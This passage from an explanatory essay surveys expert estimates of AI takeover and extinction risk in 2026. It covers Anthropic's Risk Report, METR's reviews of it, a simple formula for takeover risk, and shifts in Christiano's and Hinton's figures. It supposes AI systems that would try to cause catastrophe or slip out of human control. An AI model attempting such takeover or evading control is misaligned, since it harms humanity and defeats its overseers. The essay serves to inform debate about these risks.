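Official assessments from the same season as Hubinger's and Christiano's warnings rated the present danger as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in its models is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the testing organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's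 models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, the reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's review is a useful second opinion but only partly independent, because METR worked from Anthropic's internal report and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change before publication.

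The low rating doesn't contradict Hubinger, who said himself that the risk from current models is low and that superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement is what worries him, according to TechSpot. Roughly speaking:

risk of takeover = chance that a system would try × chance that it would succeed

Suppose, for illustration, that a system trained by present methods has a 20 per cent chance of being one that would try to cause a catastrophe. If today's version would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, the risk is two in a million. If a superintelligent version with the same alignment would succeed nine times in ten, the risk is 18 per cent. A low risk rating that depends on weak abilities therefore stops being valid as those abilities improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

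METR's next review dealt more directly with AI that automates AI research, the danger Hubinger and Christiano have in mind. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Christiano similarly expected the yearly danger to grow. His September figures put the risk at 4 per cent in the first year and 15 per cent over three years, which leaves an average of about 6 per cent for each of the two later years.

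On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Like support for a pause, the delay is consistent with the claim that the risk is serious, but it can't show that Anthropic's leaders believe anything stronger.

### Has opinion shifted?

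Comparing what the same person said at different dates is the simplest check. Christiano and Hinton have both given enough estimates to try it:

| Who and when | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | none stated | 22% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | irreversible loss of control | one year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | irreversible loss of control | three years | 15% |
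| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover or disempowerment | one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Hinton, April 2024 | "existential threat" | none stated | over 50% |
| Hinton, quoted by MIRI in 2025 | humanity wiped out | 20 years | 10% |
| Hinton, quoted by Fortune in August 2026 | human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | human extinction | none reported | 10% |

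Christiano sounds far more alarmed than he did in 2023, but much of the difference is that he is now estimating the risk over a shorter period. If he still put the total chance of takeover at 22 per cent, a 15 per cent risk within three years would leave 7 points for later years. His September figures are therefore compatible with an unchanged total and a much earlier date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads him this way in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writing that apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016.

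His account of how it would happen does seem to have changed. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he said that if AI killed people, it would most likely do so after they had "deployed a lot of A.I. everywhere", rather than "out of the blue". By November 2026 he was arguing that humans might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre.

The OpenAI board member's September and November estimates both covered one year and nearly the same outcome, so the rise looks like a real change of mind. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. How far he moved is less clear than that headline suggests. His earlier estimate of 4 per cent was already "more like" 10 than 1 in proportional terms,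 because 4 is four times 1 but 10 is only two and a half times 4.

He added that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10 per cent if companies went ahead at full speed, and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz gives his view as a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, which is on the borderline of calling catastrophe likely. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months. Constantin reports that he admits this view isn't widely held.

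Hinton's estimates have hardly changed. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10 per cent chance over 20 years becomes about 15 per cent over 30, which is in the middle of the range that Fortune quotes. His figure of over 50 per cent is the exception, perhaps partly because it covers a broader outcome. He told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

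Several other people changed their minds about speed. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has long written about AI risk, now thinks that enormous changes may come within months rather than the years he had expected (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026). Clark was unsure whether things were moving too fast. Someone who now expects a catastrophe in 2028 rather than 2040 has good reason to be more frightened, but may not think it is any more likely to happen eventually.

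The only newer result for AI researchers in general comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2024. Alexander reports that more than half of its 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave very bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the question. Researchers may have become a little more pessimistic, but a different mix of questions could also produce a gap of that size. Alexander expects the numbers would be higher now. He may well be right, but no one has published a survey that put the same question to safety researchers before and after September 2026.

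### Lists of p(doom) figures

Journalists often fill this gap with a list of famous people's p(doom)s. Three such lists appeared within eight days of Coxon's resignation. Axios put Elon Musk's estimate at "as high as 20%", Scribner at around 20 per cent and Shendruk at 10 to 30 per cent. Amodei's estimate is for a different outcome in each list. The lists combine remarks from different years, so these differences don't show that either man changed his mind that week.

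Shendruk and Scribner chose well-known people for their lists. Three of the five people in Shendruk's table run AI companies. The other two, Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, give estimates above 95 and 80 per cent respectively. They make up two-fifths of the table, but only 15 per cent of respondents at the February 2026 summit gave an estimate of 70 per cent or more. Neither list includes Christiano, Yoshua Bengio or the hundreds of less well-known safety researchers.

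A list of numbers also leaves out anyone who won't give one. Ibrahim could be listed only as "above zero", as Altman was, and Wolfe, Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't be listed at all. Scribner's list mentions both LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent. But LeCun gave a comparison with nuclear war instead of a percentage, so an average of the figures would include Yampolskiy and omit LeCun, the clearest sceptic on the list.
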